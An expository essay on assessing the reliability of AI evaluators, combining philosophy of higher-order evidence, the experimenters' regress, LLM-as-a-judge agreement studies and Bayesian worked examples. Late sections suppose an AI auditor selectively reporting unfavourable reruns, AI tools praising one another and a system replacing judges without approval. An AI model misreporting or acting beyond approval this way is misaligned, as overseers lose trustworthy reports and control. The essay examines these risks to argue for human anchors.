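David Hume described a similar problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Anyone who argues against reason has to use reasoning, and Hume compared this to a rebel against a monarch who needs a warrant with the monarch's seal. The warrant has force at first, but as the rebellion succeeds, the seal loses its authority and the warrant weakens too. In Hume's version, reason and the case against it decline together until nothing is left of either, whereas the manager's opinion of the auditor swings back and forth.

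Hume also argued for expecting a decline. We know that we make mistakes, so we should be a little less confident in any conclusion. But we may also have misjudged how often we make mistakes, so we should lower our confidence again, and so on until none remains. The weak point is that our estimate of how often we make mistakes could be too high or too low. If a manager is 75% confident in a verdict and learns that this figure may be ten points out, the right figure could as easily be 85% as 65%, so 75% is still the best estimate.

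Plantinga's argument about evolution leads to the version in which doubt and trust alternate. He did not think the return of trust helped his opponents, because whenever they trust their faculties again, they also regain the original reason for doubting them.

Some philosophers conclude that nobody can have a reason to doubt everything, because there is no stable way to respond to such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with this view. Doubt comes in degrees, and if total doubt is impossible, it is hard to say what happens when doubt is nearly total. The manager's doubt is much milder, since it covers only AI evaluators and doesn't imply that they are useless.

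### Rules that tell people to doubt them

Philosophers have found the same problem in rules about higher-order evidence. One such rule, conciliationism, says that people should become less confident in a belief when equally capable people with the same evidence disagree with them. Many capable philosophers reject conciliationism, so anyone who follows the rule should become less confident in the rule.

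Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, imagines Connie, who is 99% confident in conciliationism, and Steadman, who is equally confident that people should stick to their own reading of the evidence. Connie considers Steadman her equal, so she follows her rule and drops to 50%. She now thinks there is an even chance that Steadman's rule is right, and under his rule she should have stayed at 99%. Splitting the difference takes her to about 75%. At 75% she mostly believes in her own rule again, and under that rule she should be at 50%, so she should come down to about 62%, and so on.

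The swings get smaller each time. Christensen credits the philosopher Matt Weiner with pointing out that such a process has a stable end point. If c is Connie's final confidence, then:

c = c × 50% + (1 − c) × 99%

This gives about 66%, so a loop can settle on an answer. But Christensen doubts that the answer makes sense. As Connie becomes more confident in her own rule, she gives more weight to its instruction to doubt the rule. Believing Steadman's rule more also makes her more confident that Steadman is wrong.

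Elga (2007) argues in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that the problem refutes any rule that can tell people to abandon it, because such a rule gives inconsistent advice. He compares it to a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster but also tells its readers to follow a rival magazine, which recommends a different one. His solution is to be conciliatory about most things but not about how to respond to disagreement, because he thinks any consistent fundamental rule needs this kind of exemption.

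Christensen objects that thinking about disagreement is as error-prone as other philosophical thinking. People who used the exemption would have to believe, without evidence, that they were unusually reliable on this topic or unusually lucky. Blessenohl's *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* also rejects Elga's defence of the exemption. The dispute continues, with Dixon's *No hope for conciliationism* (2024) arguing that the rule undermines itself and *More hope for conciliationism* defending the rule.

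Elga's exemption wouldn't help the manager anyway, because the auditor's findings would still count against the auditor even if the manager were completely certain of the rule "discount unreliable sources". *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* makes a similar point about people. Someone whose opinion you respect may say things that undermine their own standing, and many solutions for self-undermining rules don't work in that case.

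Christensen's alternative is to keep following the rule while doubting it. A doctor who learns that she is badly short of sleep should lose some confidence in her diagnosis, even if the diagnosis was correct and she doubts the rule that requires this. In 2013 this approach seemed to conflict with the ideal that people's beliefs should fit their views about which beliefs are rational. Christensen accepted that in some situations every option falls short of some ideal.

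Christensen later suggests, in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, that people may lose nothing by holding a belief they consider irrational. In his example, a student called Dara has professors who wrongly teach that only deduction can make a belief rational. Dara wonders whether to throw away his sandwich, since his only evidence that it isn't poisonous is past experience. His favourite professor begs him not to, explaining that beliefs based on experience are mostly accurate, just not rational. Dara can sensibly go on trusting the sandwich while believing that his trust is irrational, because what matters in deciding whether to eat it is whether the belief is accurate. A company could likewise keep using a method of weighing evidence that philosophers dispute, provided it has good reason to expect accurate results.

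### Ignoring the doubt, or setting the reasoning aside

A more drastic response is to deny that higher-order evidence defeats beliefs in this way. *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (Lasonen-Aarnio, 2013) describes a mountaineer who has correctly checked an anchor and a rope, and then learns that thin air may be impairing their reasoning. The climber now has two good rules that conflict, one to believe what the checks support and another to suspend judgement. Adding an exception for thin air to the first rule only postpones the problem, because the climber could also get evidence against the amended rule. *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* (Skipper) replies that rules can include such exceptions, but grants that each layer of exceptions requires another.

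Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be justified even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. This has odd consequences. In an example from Whiting's *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, a detective's clues show that the butler is innocent, but a trusted assistant says that it would be irrational to believe this. A detective who can rationally accept both might release the butler while advising colleagues to prevent the release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sophie Horowitz's objection that Aisha, the pilot in thin air, could also bootstrap by trusting each of a long series of calculations, counting them all as correct and concluding that the altitude had never affected her.

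Even if Lasonen-Aarnio is right about the climber, the company is in a different position. The climber did the checks and understands why they support the conclusion, but the company has only the auditor's verdict, and how strongly that supports the conclusion depends on how reliable the auditor is.

Philosophers who do accept this kind of defeat usually add an independence principle, under which people should set aside their reasoning when they estimate how likely it is to be right. *Deferring to Doubt* illustrates why with a detective who has worked all night and concludes that Lucy stole some jewels. A colleague points out that the detective's late-night conclusions have been no better than chance. The detective could go through the evidence again, find that it still points to Lucy, and decide that this must be one of the lucky nights. The independence principle rules this out, and it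 would also stop the company from answering doubts about its auditor by having the auditor explain why its flags were correct.

It is harder to say how much reasoning to set aside. If people set aside all reasoning from the past to the future, they can't show that the sun will rise tomorrow. Christensen and Katia Vavova propose that people should change their minds when they have independent reason to think they are mistaken, but not just because they lack independent reason to think they are right. *Deferring to Doubt* argues that the aim of having accurate beliefs can't justify any distinction of this kind.

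The company can make a lot of progress without deciding where the line is. Its staff can set aside whether any AI verdict is correct and still know which verdicts the judge and the auditor gave.

### One calculation instead of a loop

An example from Christensen shows where the manager goes wrong. Eva has become less confident in a philosophical theory because Felix, whom she respects, rejects it. Felix then recommends a guide to philosophical opinion, which also rejects the theory. If Felix got his view from the guide, Eva shouldn't lower her confidence a second time. Likewise, someone who has read a forecast of rain learns nothing more from a friend who expects rain because of the same forecast. A rule that takes all of Eva's evidence into account at once gives her a single answer, so her reasoning can't go in circles.

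The manager can do the same by listing the possibilities and asking how likely the evidence would be under each. Suppose AI evaluators are equally likely to be 90% reliable or 60% reliable on yes-or-no questions. Whichever figure is right applies to both the judge and the auditor, and their errors are independent. This is what would happen, on average, on 100 questions in each case:

| | If AI evaluators are 90% reliable | If AI evaluators are 60% reliable |
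|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 36 |
| Only the judge wrong | 9 | 24 |
| Only the auditor wrong | 9 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 16 |

Now suppose the judge and the auditor disagree about one question. They disagree on 18 questions in the first column and 48 in the second, so the probability that AI evaluators are only 60% reliable rises from 50% to 48/(18 + 48), or about 73%.

The auditor's accusation against the judge is less well supported. The judge is wrong in 33 of the table's 66 disagreements, and the auditor is wrong in the other 33. A disagreement therefore raises each one's chance of being wrong about the question from 25% to 50%. The manager now has more reason to think that AI evaluators are poor and to check this question, but no reason to take the auditor's side.

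The second column already assumes that the auditor is only 60% reliable, and the disagreement still supports it. Ignoring the disagreement because the auditor is probably unreliable would count the same evidence twice, as it would have for Carol on the island.

The method works even for the extreme conclusion that AI evaluators are guessing. Two evaluators that guessed independently would disagree on about 500 of 1,000 pairs, so a count near 500 would support that conclusion. If it is true, the auditor's flags don't show which verdicts are wrong. But the evidence for it is the number of disagreements, which staff can count in the log.

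The company counted 170 disagreements in the 1,000 pairs, which weakens the case for its announcement. If AI evaluators were 60% reliable, the judge and the auditor should have disagreed on about 480 pairs, and if they were 90% reliable, on about 180. On these assumptions the audit is overwhelming evidence for 90%, even though each disagreement taken alone is evidence for 60%. The audit as a whole would favour 60% only if the two disagreed on more than about 32% of the pairs.

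That result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Two evaluators that were each right only 60% of the time could also disagree on 170 pairs if they were both wrong on 315 others. It also depends on the judge and the auditor being equally reliable. A perfect judge and an auditor that guessed at random would disagree on about half the pairs, and so would two random guessers. The calculation isn't circular, but the critic still has to defend its assumptions.

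### Doubting an instrument and doubting oneself

The manager can do this calculation because the doubts are about AI evaluators, not the manager's own arithmetic. Lasonen-Aarnio considers someone who learns they have taken a drug that makes people bad at adjusting their beliefs to new evidence. That person can't safely adjust their beliefs to this news either, because the drug may affect that adjustment too.

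The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* notes that "There is a cat in the distance, and she is severely near-sighted" is a sensible thing to say when "she" is another person. "There is a cat in the distance, and I am severely near-sighted" is strange if the speaker is relying on eyesight and isn't using the second half to warn that the first may be wrong.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen studied the extreme case of an "anti-expert" about a claim, someone who either believes it when it is false or doesn't believe it when it is true. Suppose you believe it is raining and know that you believe it. To call yourself an anti-expert about the rain, you would have to accept either that you believe it is raining and it isn't, or that you don't believe it is raining and it is. Each contradicts something you already think. Anyone with consistent beliefs and full knowledge of what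 they believe therefore cannot think they are an anti-expert about a particular claim, however good the evidence.

In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish a faculty that is merely unreliable from one that tends to give wrong answers, and prove limits on how mistaken people can reasonably think they are. These limits also rule out some milder doubts. If you are more than 99% sure of a claim and know that you are, you can't coherently think there is more than a 5% chance that you are wrong.

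Egan and Elga advise changing the belief, after which you can say that you *were* an anti-expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves the change without a reason, because if only your past self was an anti-expert, it isn't clear why your present self should revise anything. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people can sometimes be more rational for believing that they are anti-experts.

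None of this is a problem when a person doubts an instrument. If a thermometer always reads five degrees too high, its owner can say without contradiction that it reads 25 and the temperature is 20, because the reading isn't the owner's belief. Similarly, if tests with known answers show that an auditor is wrong on 80% of yes-or-no questions, staff can believe the opposite of each verdict on similar questions and be right 80% of the time.

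People can sometimes treat their own first thoughts like this. Christensen describes Chen, who learns that she has taken a drug that makes people get logic problems wrong 90% of the time while feeling clear-headed. She works through an argument, finds it invalid and concludes that it is probably valid. This works as long as the drug affects only her logic and not her ability to correct for it. An AI evaluator could reverse its first answers too, but someone would have to use a method unaffected by the same fault to find out whether they needed reversing.

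### When AI produces the whole critique

So far, AI has supplied the verdicts, while people have chosen the questions, counted the disagreements and done the arithmetic. AI systems can now do much of that work too. BiasScope's teacher model proposed the biases to test, and the agents in Epoch AI's experiment planned their own tests and wrote up the results.

Suppose the company asks an AI system to find out whether AI evaluators are reliable, and the system reports that they are not. The manager is still reading an instrument, but the reading is now an entire study. Staff could previously count the disagreements themselves, but now that count also comes from an AI system.

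The manager can still do a joint calculation, using the fact that the system produced this report as the evidence. Suppose again that AI is equally likely to be 90% or 60% reliable, and that the same reliability applies to each of the study's five steps: choosing the pairs, designing the test, running it, analysing the results and writing them up. Mistakes at different steps are independent. The report reaches the right conclusion if every step is correct; otherwise, its conclusion is no better than a coin toss.

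| | If AI is 90% reliable | If AI is 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five steps are correct | 59.0% | 7.8% |
| Chance that the report says "60% reliable" | 20.5% | 53.9% |

An unfavourable report raises the probability that AI is only 60% reliable from 50% to about 72%, so even a critique written entirely by AI doesn't necessarily undermine itself. But the study behind this report has only about a 10% chance of being free of mistakes. The manager should take the general conclusion seriously while giving little weight to details such as which biases the judges have or how often they err.

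Those figures assume that AI systems are as good at research as they are at judging, which may be false. If they did each step correctly 90% of the time, regardless of how well they judged, the same report would raise the probability to about 80%, and the chance that the study was sound would be 59%. The company would learn more from such a report if it knew how well the system had done on earlier studies whose results people had checked.

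Selective reporting can remove most of the report's value. Suppose the system runs the study ten times and shows the company one unfavourable report if it gets any. Under the original assumptions, it would get at least one about 90% of the time if AI were 90% reliable, and almost always if AI were 60% reliable. Seeing the report would raise the probability that AI is 60% reliable only from 50% to about 53%. The reruns in Epoch AI's experiment show that this is a realistic worry.

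An AI auditor can also mislead through an error that is hard to spot. If it overrates long answers, it may label the longer answer in each pair as correct. It could then run the test and analyse the results perfectly, yet report that a judge without this bias was unreliable. A second AI system with the same bias might review the study and approve it. Staff would be more likely to notice the error if they read some of the pairs themselves.

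If the company lets the system act on its own report, for instance by replacing judges without anyone's approval, the company loses its outside position altogether. The system is then like Aisha deciding whether to fly on to Hawaii with no control tower to redo her calculation.

The eighth condition for a sound critique applies when the critique's conclusion also covers its own auditor. The critic must ask how likely all the evidence would be if AI evaluators were good, and how likely it would be if they were poor, counting each piece only once. That evidence includes any part of the study that AI carried out, so the critic must also allow for AI having done that part badly.

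## What can end the chain of evaluators?

A company that doubts its judge can check it with an auditor, and can check the auditor with a second auditor, but then the second auditor needs checking too. The company can't keep adding evaluators forever, and using two evaluators to check each other is little better than Roxanne checking her fuel gauge against itself. The company therefore has to stop at something it trusts without a further AI check, and it needs a reason for stopping there.

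### Eyesight, memory and other basic sources

Philosophers call an ancient version of this puzzle the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it from two plausible claims. You can know that a source's report is true only if you first know that the source is reliable, and you can know that the source is reliable only if you first know that some of its reports are true. You could check those reports with another source, but the same two claims apply to that source too. Since nobody has infinitely many sources, you eventually return to one you have already used.

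William Alston argued that everyone is in this position with the most basic sources of belief, such as perception, memory and reasoning. Suppose you try to show that perception is reliable by checking a hundred things you have seen, and you find that nearly all of them were as they looked. You checked by looking again, touching things or reading instruments, all of which rely on perception. The argument doesn't use its conclusion as a premise, but if someone kept challenging the premises, you would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of perception. Alston called this "epistemic circularity".

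Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion. If reliable processes produce justified beliefs and perception is in fact reliable, then the premises are justified and the conclusion follows. But he saw that a crystal-ball gazer could give the same argument for crystal gazing, so the argument doesn't help anyone tell which sources deserve trust.

Richard Fumerton rejects any theory that permits this kind of circularity. Thomas Reid held that we know directly, by common sense, that our faculties are reliable, but this relies on common sense to establish its own reliability. Wittgenstein compared some assumptions to hinges, which must stay fixed for a door to turn. Crispin Wright develops this into the view that we are entitled to certain assumptions without evidence. Critics reply that this shows only that we can't do without the assumptions, which no sceptic denied.

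Another reply is that we would notice if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, because it would produce many contradictions. Swapping the order of two answers to test an evaluator relies on the same reasoning. Neither check would catch errors that are consistent.

Some philosophers think that a circular argument is harmless until somebody has a reason to doubt the source, and that it can't remove the doubt then. Roxanne is a problem for this view, since she had no doubts about her gauge and still learned nothing. But it seems right that a circular argument can't remove doubt, which is why a vendor can't answer evidence of a judge's faults with the judge's own approval.

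The company doesn't need to solve Alston's problem, because an AI judge is not a basic source. People can check it in other ways and end the chain at a source that nobody in the dispute doubts. A vendor who rejected what the company's staff read off a calculator would also have to reject its own sales figures.

### The experimenters' regress

Physicists face a similar circle when they build a new kind of instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the case of Joseph Weber, who made an early claim to have detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. Six other experiments found nothing, perhaps because there was nothing to find, or perhaps because their detectors were bad. *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarises Collins's difficulty: a correct result is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct result.

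Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, says that negative results alone did not discredit Weber's claims. Certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. Collins concludes that data can't settle such a dispute in the short term while some scientists are still willing to argue, but does not conclude that gravitational waves are a social invention.

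Allan Franklin replies that the physicists had good reasons, which he and a co-author give in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Experiment in Physics* (1998). Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. The critics exchanged data and programs, and found no waves when they tried Weber's method on their own data. A programming error of Weber's also created false matches between two detectors. He once reported matches between recordings made four hours apart, a mistake one can recognize without a working detector.

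Collins argues in reply, on a Cardiff University page about his research, that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept calibration with artificial pulses, which may not affect a detector as a gravitational wave would. Franklin concedes, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that this case was unusual, but says that the right calibration signal is clear in most experiments. He also quotes Collins's admission that no regress arose over one type of laser, because everyone could see whether it vaporised concrete.

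A judge of computer programs is much like the laser, because staff can check its verdicts by running the programs. A judge of short stories is closer to Weber's detector. If the company tests its auditor on pairs with planted errors, the vendor can object, as Weber could have, that planted errors differ from real ones. The objection deserves an answer, because an evaluator's error rates do change with the material. But the vendor should have to say how the errors differ, and the company can reply by having staff check some real verdicts.

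Later teams of physicists had fake signals secretly inserted into their data, which gave the analysts practice for a real detection. Collins notes that the analysts still had to agree on what the data meant. He also admits that when a signal arrived on Monday, 14 September 2015, he had decided by Thursday that it was real. Since then, physicists have been able to judge a new experiment partly by whether it finds gravitational waves.

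### Four kinds of anchor

An anchor is a source of correct answers that is independent of the evaluators under test. The available anchors differ considerably in what they cover.

| Anchor | What it can settle | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether a conclusion follows from exact definitions | The formal statement may not match what people meant |
| Program tests | Whether software works on the tested inputs | Other inputs may break it, and the tests may be faulty |
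| Later outcomes | Whether a forecast came true or a repair held | Answers come late, and a trusted forecast can change the outcome |
| Human labels | Almost anything people can judge | People disagree, make mistakes and cost money |

The anchors that are hardest to dispute cover the fewest questions. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article about AI tools for finding out what is true, attributes coding agents' success partly to good access to correct answers. Forecasting also has good access to them, at least over short periods. Conceptual research has very little, because it is hard to tell whether a clarification is real or merely satisfying.

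Human labels cover the most cases, but they become less useful over time. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, relied on experts and acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models to the comparison also gets harder as the original experts become unavailable.

Some sets of labels that appear to come from humans were partly produced by a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. An AI judge that agrees with these labels is mostly agreeing with another model. The paper discloses this, but a reader who saw only the agreement figure would not know it.

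*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) handles a similar weakness well. It studies what AI judges overlook, using a small language model to decide whether each judge's complaint points to the right passage. No person audited those decisions. The paper therefore pairs every claim that depends on the small model with one that doesn't, and tells readers to give more weight to the claim that doesn't.

### How closely do judges match people?

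Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They concluded that AI judges are a practical way to approximate human preferences.

If two people disagree on 20% of comparisons, no judge can match them more than 90% of the time on average, because it can't side with both. A score in the eighties is not far below that ceiling, but it measures how often the judge agrees with people, who can be wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) complain in *JudgeBench* that most earlier tests of judges focused on human preferences.

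In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this difficulty by having judges mark trivia answers against a list of correct ones, a task on which people hardly disagree. Thirteen judges, made up of eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs, marked nine models' answers to 400 questions. On a scale that discounts agreement by chance, where 100 is perfect, people scored 96 and the best judge 88.

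The human figure slightly overstates how well people agree, because it compares each of three markers with a majority verdict that includes the marker's own vote. Before correcting for chance agreement, the markers matched the majority 98.5% of the time, which implies that two of them matched each other about 97% of the time, still a very high rate. Thakur and colleagues also found that even the best judges could give a model a score up to 5 points away from the human one. Yet a poor marker can still rank models well if it is equally harsh to all of them, and a program that only checked whether a listed answer appeared in the response ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did.

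Those judges date from 2024, and newer ones often agree with people about as much as people agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports agreement within the human range on all three qualities its judges scored.

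A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the majority opinion. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 70% of experts prefer the same one. Two experts chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. This could explain why, in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The judge may have been good at predicting the usual opinion without being a better scientist.

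Averages can also hide where the disagreement is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore groups items by how much the human raters agreed and compares the judges with people within each group. A judge's failures are stronger evidence against it when people nearly all agree than when they are split.

### When there is no single right answer

People may disagree because one of them is wrong, or because the question has more than one defensible answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gave three trained examiners and 26 AI judges the same 15 essays from the Thai bar exam. People and models agreed fairly well where the regulations specified how to mark both parts of the rubric. But where the regulations didn't specify how to mark the quality of the reasoning, two examiners read the rubric one way and the third read it another way, and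 both readings were coherent. Twenty-two of the AI judges scored in or near the range of the two who agreed, and none consistently scored in the third examiner's range.

A company that chose a judge for its agreement with this panel would adopt the majority reading without deciding to. Someone who holds the minority reading would find the judge unreliable, but it would not have made a mistake that both sides recognise. Since reliability depends on the standard of correctness, the critic has to choose a standard and state it. Whichever standard the critic chooses, both sides can object if the judge gives a mark that neither reading supports, or marks one candidate under one reading and the next under the other.

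Even the best-known human standard may be disputed. *Judge AI* (2026) used a language model to repeat an experiment originally run on courtroom judges, and the model applied the law more accurately than the judges had. Its decisions closely resembled those of students, and few people would want students to serve as judges. Whether the model was the better judge depends on how strictly judges should follow the law, which legal scholars have debated for centuries.

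Calling a preference a bias also requires a standard. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a way to correct a judge's preference for long answers, using summaries that people had scored. Those people also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones, lowering its score from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction helped only where the judge's preference was absent from the true ranking, and nobody can tell where that is without knowing something about the true ranking.

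### How many human labels can a judge save?

Human labels are expensive, so a company might collect a few and have an AI judge provide the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much this can save.

The method they study has the judge mark a very large number of a model's answers as right or wrong, while people mark a small random sample. The sample shows how far the judge's average mark is from the human one, and the company corrects for the difference. As with the company's random checks of its auditor's flags, the result is right on average however bad the judge is, but with a better judge the company needs fewer labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones, then:

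value of each human label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels without a judge

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's accuracy in marking answers is at least as good as chance but no higher than the model's accuracy in giving them. Using the judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 of the right ones, so it also makes 100 mistakes. A rejected answer is then as likely to be right as wrong, so the company still needs people to find out how many mistakes the model made. Here ρ² is 0.44 and each human label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels used alone, so 500 labels give as precise an estimate as 900. If the judge rejected only 10 right answers, each label would be worth about 10.

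In tests on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the correction saved less than half of the labels except when strong models judged a much weaker one. In earlier studies, the same kind of correction rarely made one label worth more than 1.5 labels without it.

The limit also applies to auditors, with the judge as the model being tested. In the example where the company's judge was right 90% of the time and its auditor 89%, 200 random human checks combined with the auditor's flags are equivalent to at most about 290 checks without the auditor. Checking a larger share of the flagged verdicts, as the company plans to, raises this to about 390. Dorner and colleagues assume a random sample and note that more sophisticated sampling can save somewhat more human checks. A judge can also save more when judging is much easier than the task itself, as may be the case when checking reported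 flaws in proofs.

The correction doesn't require trusting the judge, but it does require trusting the random draw and the human labels, which the proof treats as correct. If the labellers share a mistaken preference for long answers, the corrected score will include that bias.

### Testing an evaluator without the answers

For some tasks, even a small set of labels is hard to get. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) proposes a "No-Data Algorithm" that tests whether an evaluator knows the right labels without using any labels during the test. The algorithm borrows from cryptography, where people can prove that they know a secret without revealing it.

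The evaluator receives an item and a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. It claims to know how the criteria combine into a final label. The test then goes as follows:

1. The evaluator produces a second item that it considers similar, with a label that should match the first item's.
2. A verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One checks whether the parts of the two items meet the same criteria, and the other checks whether the whole rubric gives the same result for both.
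3. If the evaluator passes, the two repeat the process for a set number of rounds. A single failure ends the test for that item.

The idea is that an evaluator without the right knowledge can prepare for one challenge but not both. De Wynter puts the chance of failing to detect such an evaluator at (1/4)ʳ after r rounds, or about 1.6% after three. That may be too low, because an evaluator that could always prepare for one challenge would seem to have an even chance of facing it in each round, which would make the figure 12.5%. More rounds would reduce this chance.

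De Wynter tried the method on West Frisian, a language with very few labelled datasets. GPT-4.1 judged whether a chatbot's responses met six criteria. It passed the challenges on about 87% of the items, and 76% of its ordinary labels were correct. In a second test, it was given an almost unrelated rubric that it could not apply. It passed on about 1% of the items, and its labels were no better than chance. A smaller model with poor West Frisian passed on only 35% of the items even with the right rubric.

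Those results are impressive, but the method requires trust in several assumptions. The rubric has to be right, as de Wynter stresses, because the test measures only what it specifies. The theorem about the final labels' accuracy also assumes that an evaluator bluffs exactly when it mislabels an item.

That assumption failed badly in the paper's other experiment, in which two evaluators labelled strings of zeros and ones. A simple decision tree passed the challenges on every item but got only 62% of the labels right, where guessing would get 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini passed on 81% of the items and got 99.8% of the labels right. A company that chose by success rate on the challenges would have picked the decision tree. Producing a convincing similar item is apparently a different skill from labelling one.

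The verifier also matters. For the strings, it was a simple program that anyone could inspect, but for West Frisian it was GPT-4.1 again, with different instructions. De Wynter denies that this is circular, because the two roles involve different tasks and the verifier's instructions had been tuned on a case with known answers. That is a reasonable defence, but native speakers had supplied those answers, and a model that misreads a West Frisian phrase may misread it in both roles. The algorithm is better understood as extending trust from labelled items to unlabelled ones than as creating trust without labels.

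### Tools that recommend themselves

An anchor helps only while people keep using it. Forethought warns of "trust lock-in", in which people come to rely on AI tools that don't deserve their trust, and those tools keep recommending themselves. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a mediocre tool might arrive early and its developer has a commercial reason to let it praise itself and criticize its rivals.

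The company could reach this point gradually. It asks its AI assistant which auditor to buy, and the assistant suggests one from its own developer. The auditor approves the judge, and the judge rates the assistant highly. Because every report is good, the company cuts its budget for human checks. After a few years, its only evidence that the tools work is their favorable evaluations of one another. If a rival offers a better auditor, the company will ask the assistant to evaluate it.

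Alston once defended our reliance on perception and memory partly by arguing that we could hardly give them up, though he later dropped the argument. A company might find its AI tools equally hard to give up, but that would be no reason to believe their outputs.

Forethought also worries that errors could build up when AI judgments serve as the correct answers for later AI systems, as in the example of auditors trained on their predecessors. Human labels could stop this, but they become relatively more expensive as AI takes over the rest of the work, so companies will be tempted to cut them. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can inspect, with records that could settle disputes about which tools to trust. The company could also have staff check a fresh random sample of verdicts each year, keep the results away from the tools, and test rival auditors on the same sample.

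The ninth condition for a sound critique is that its chain of checks must end in an anchor. The anchor must cover the kind of verdict in dispute, and people must be able to trust it without relying on the evaluators in question. The critic should name the anchor and report how often it is wrong or divided. Where people reasonably disagree about the right answer, the critic should also state which standard the judge has failed to meet.
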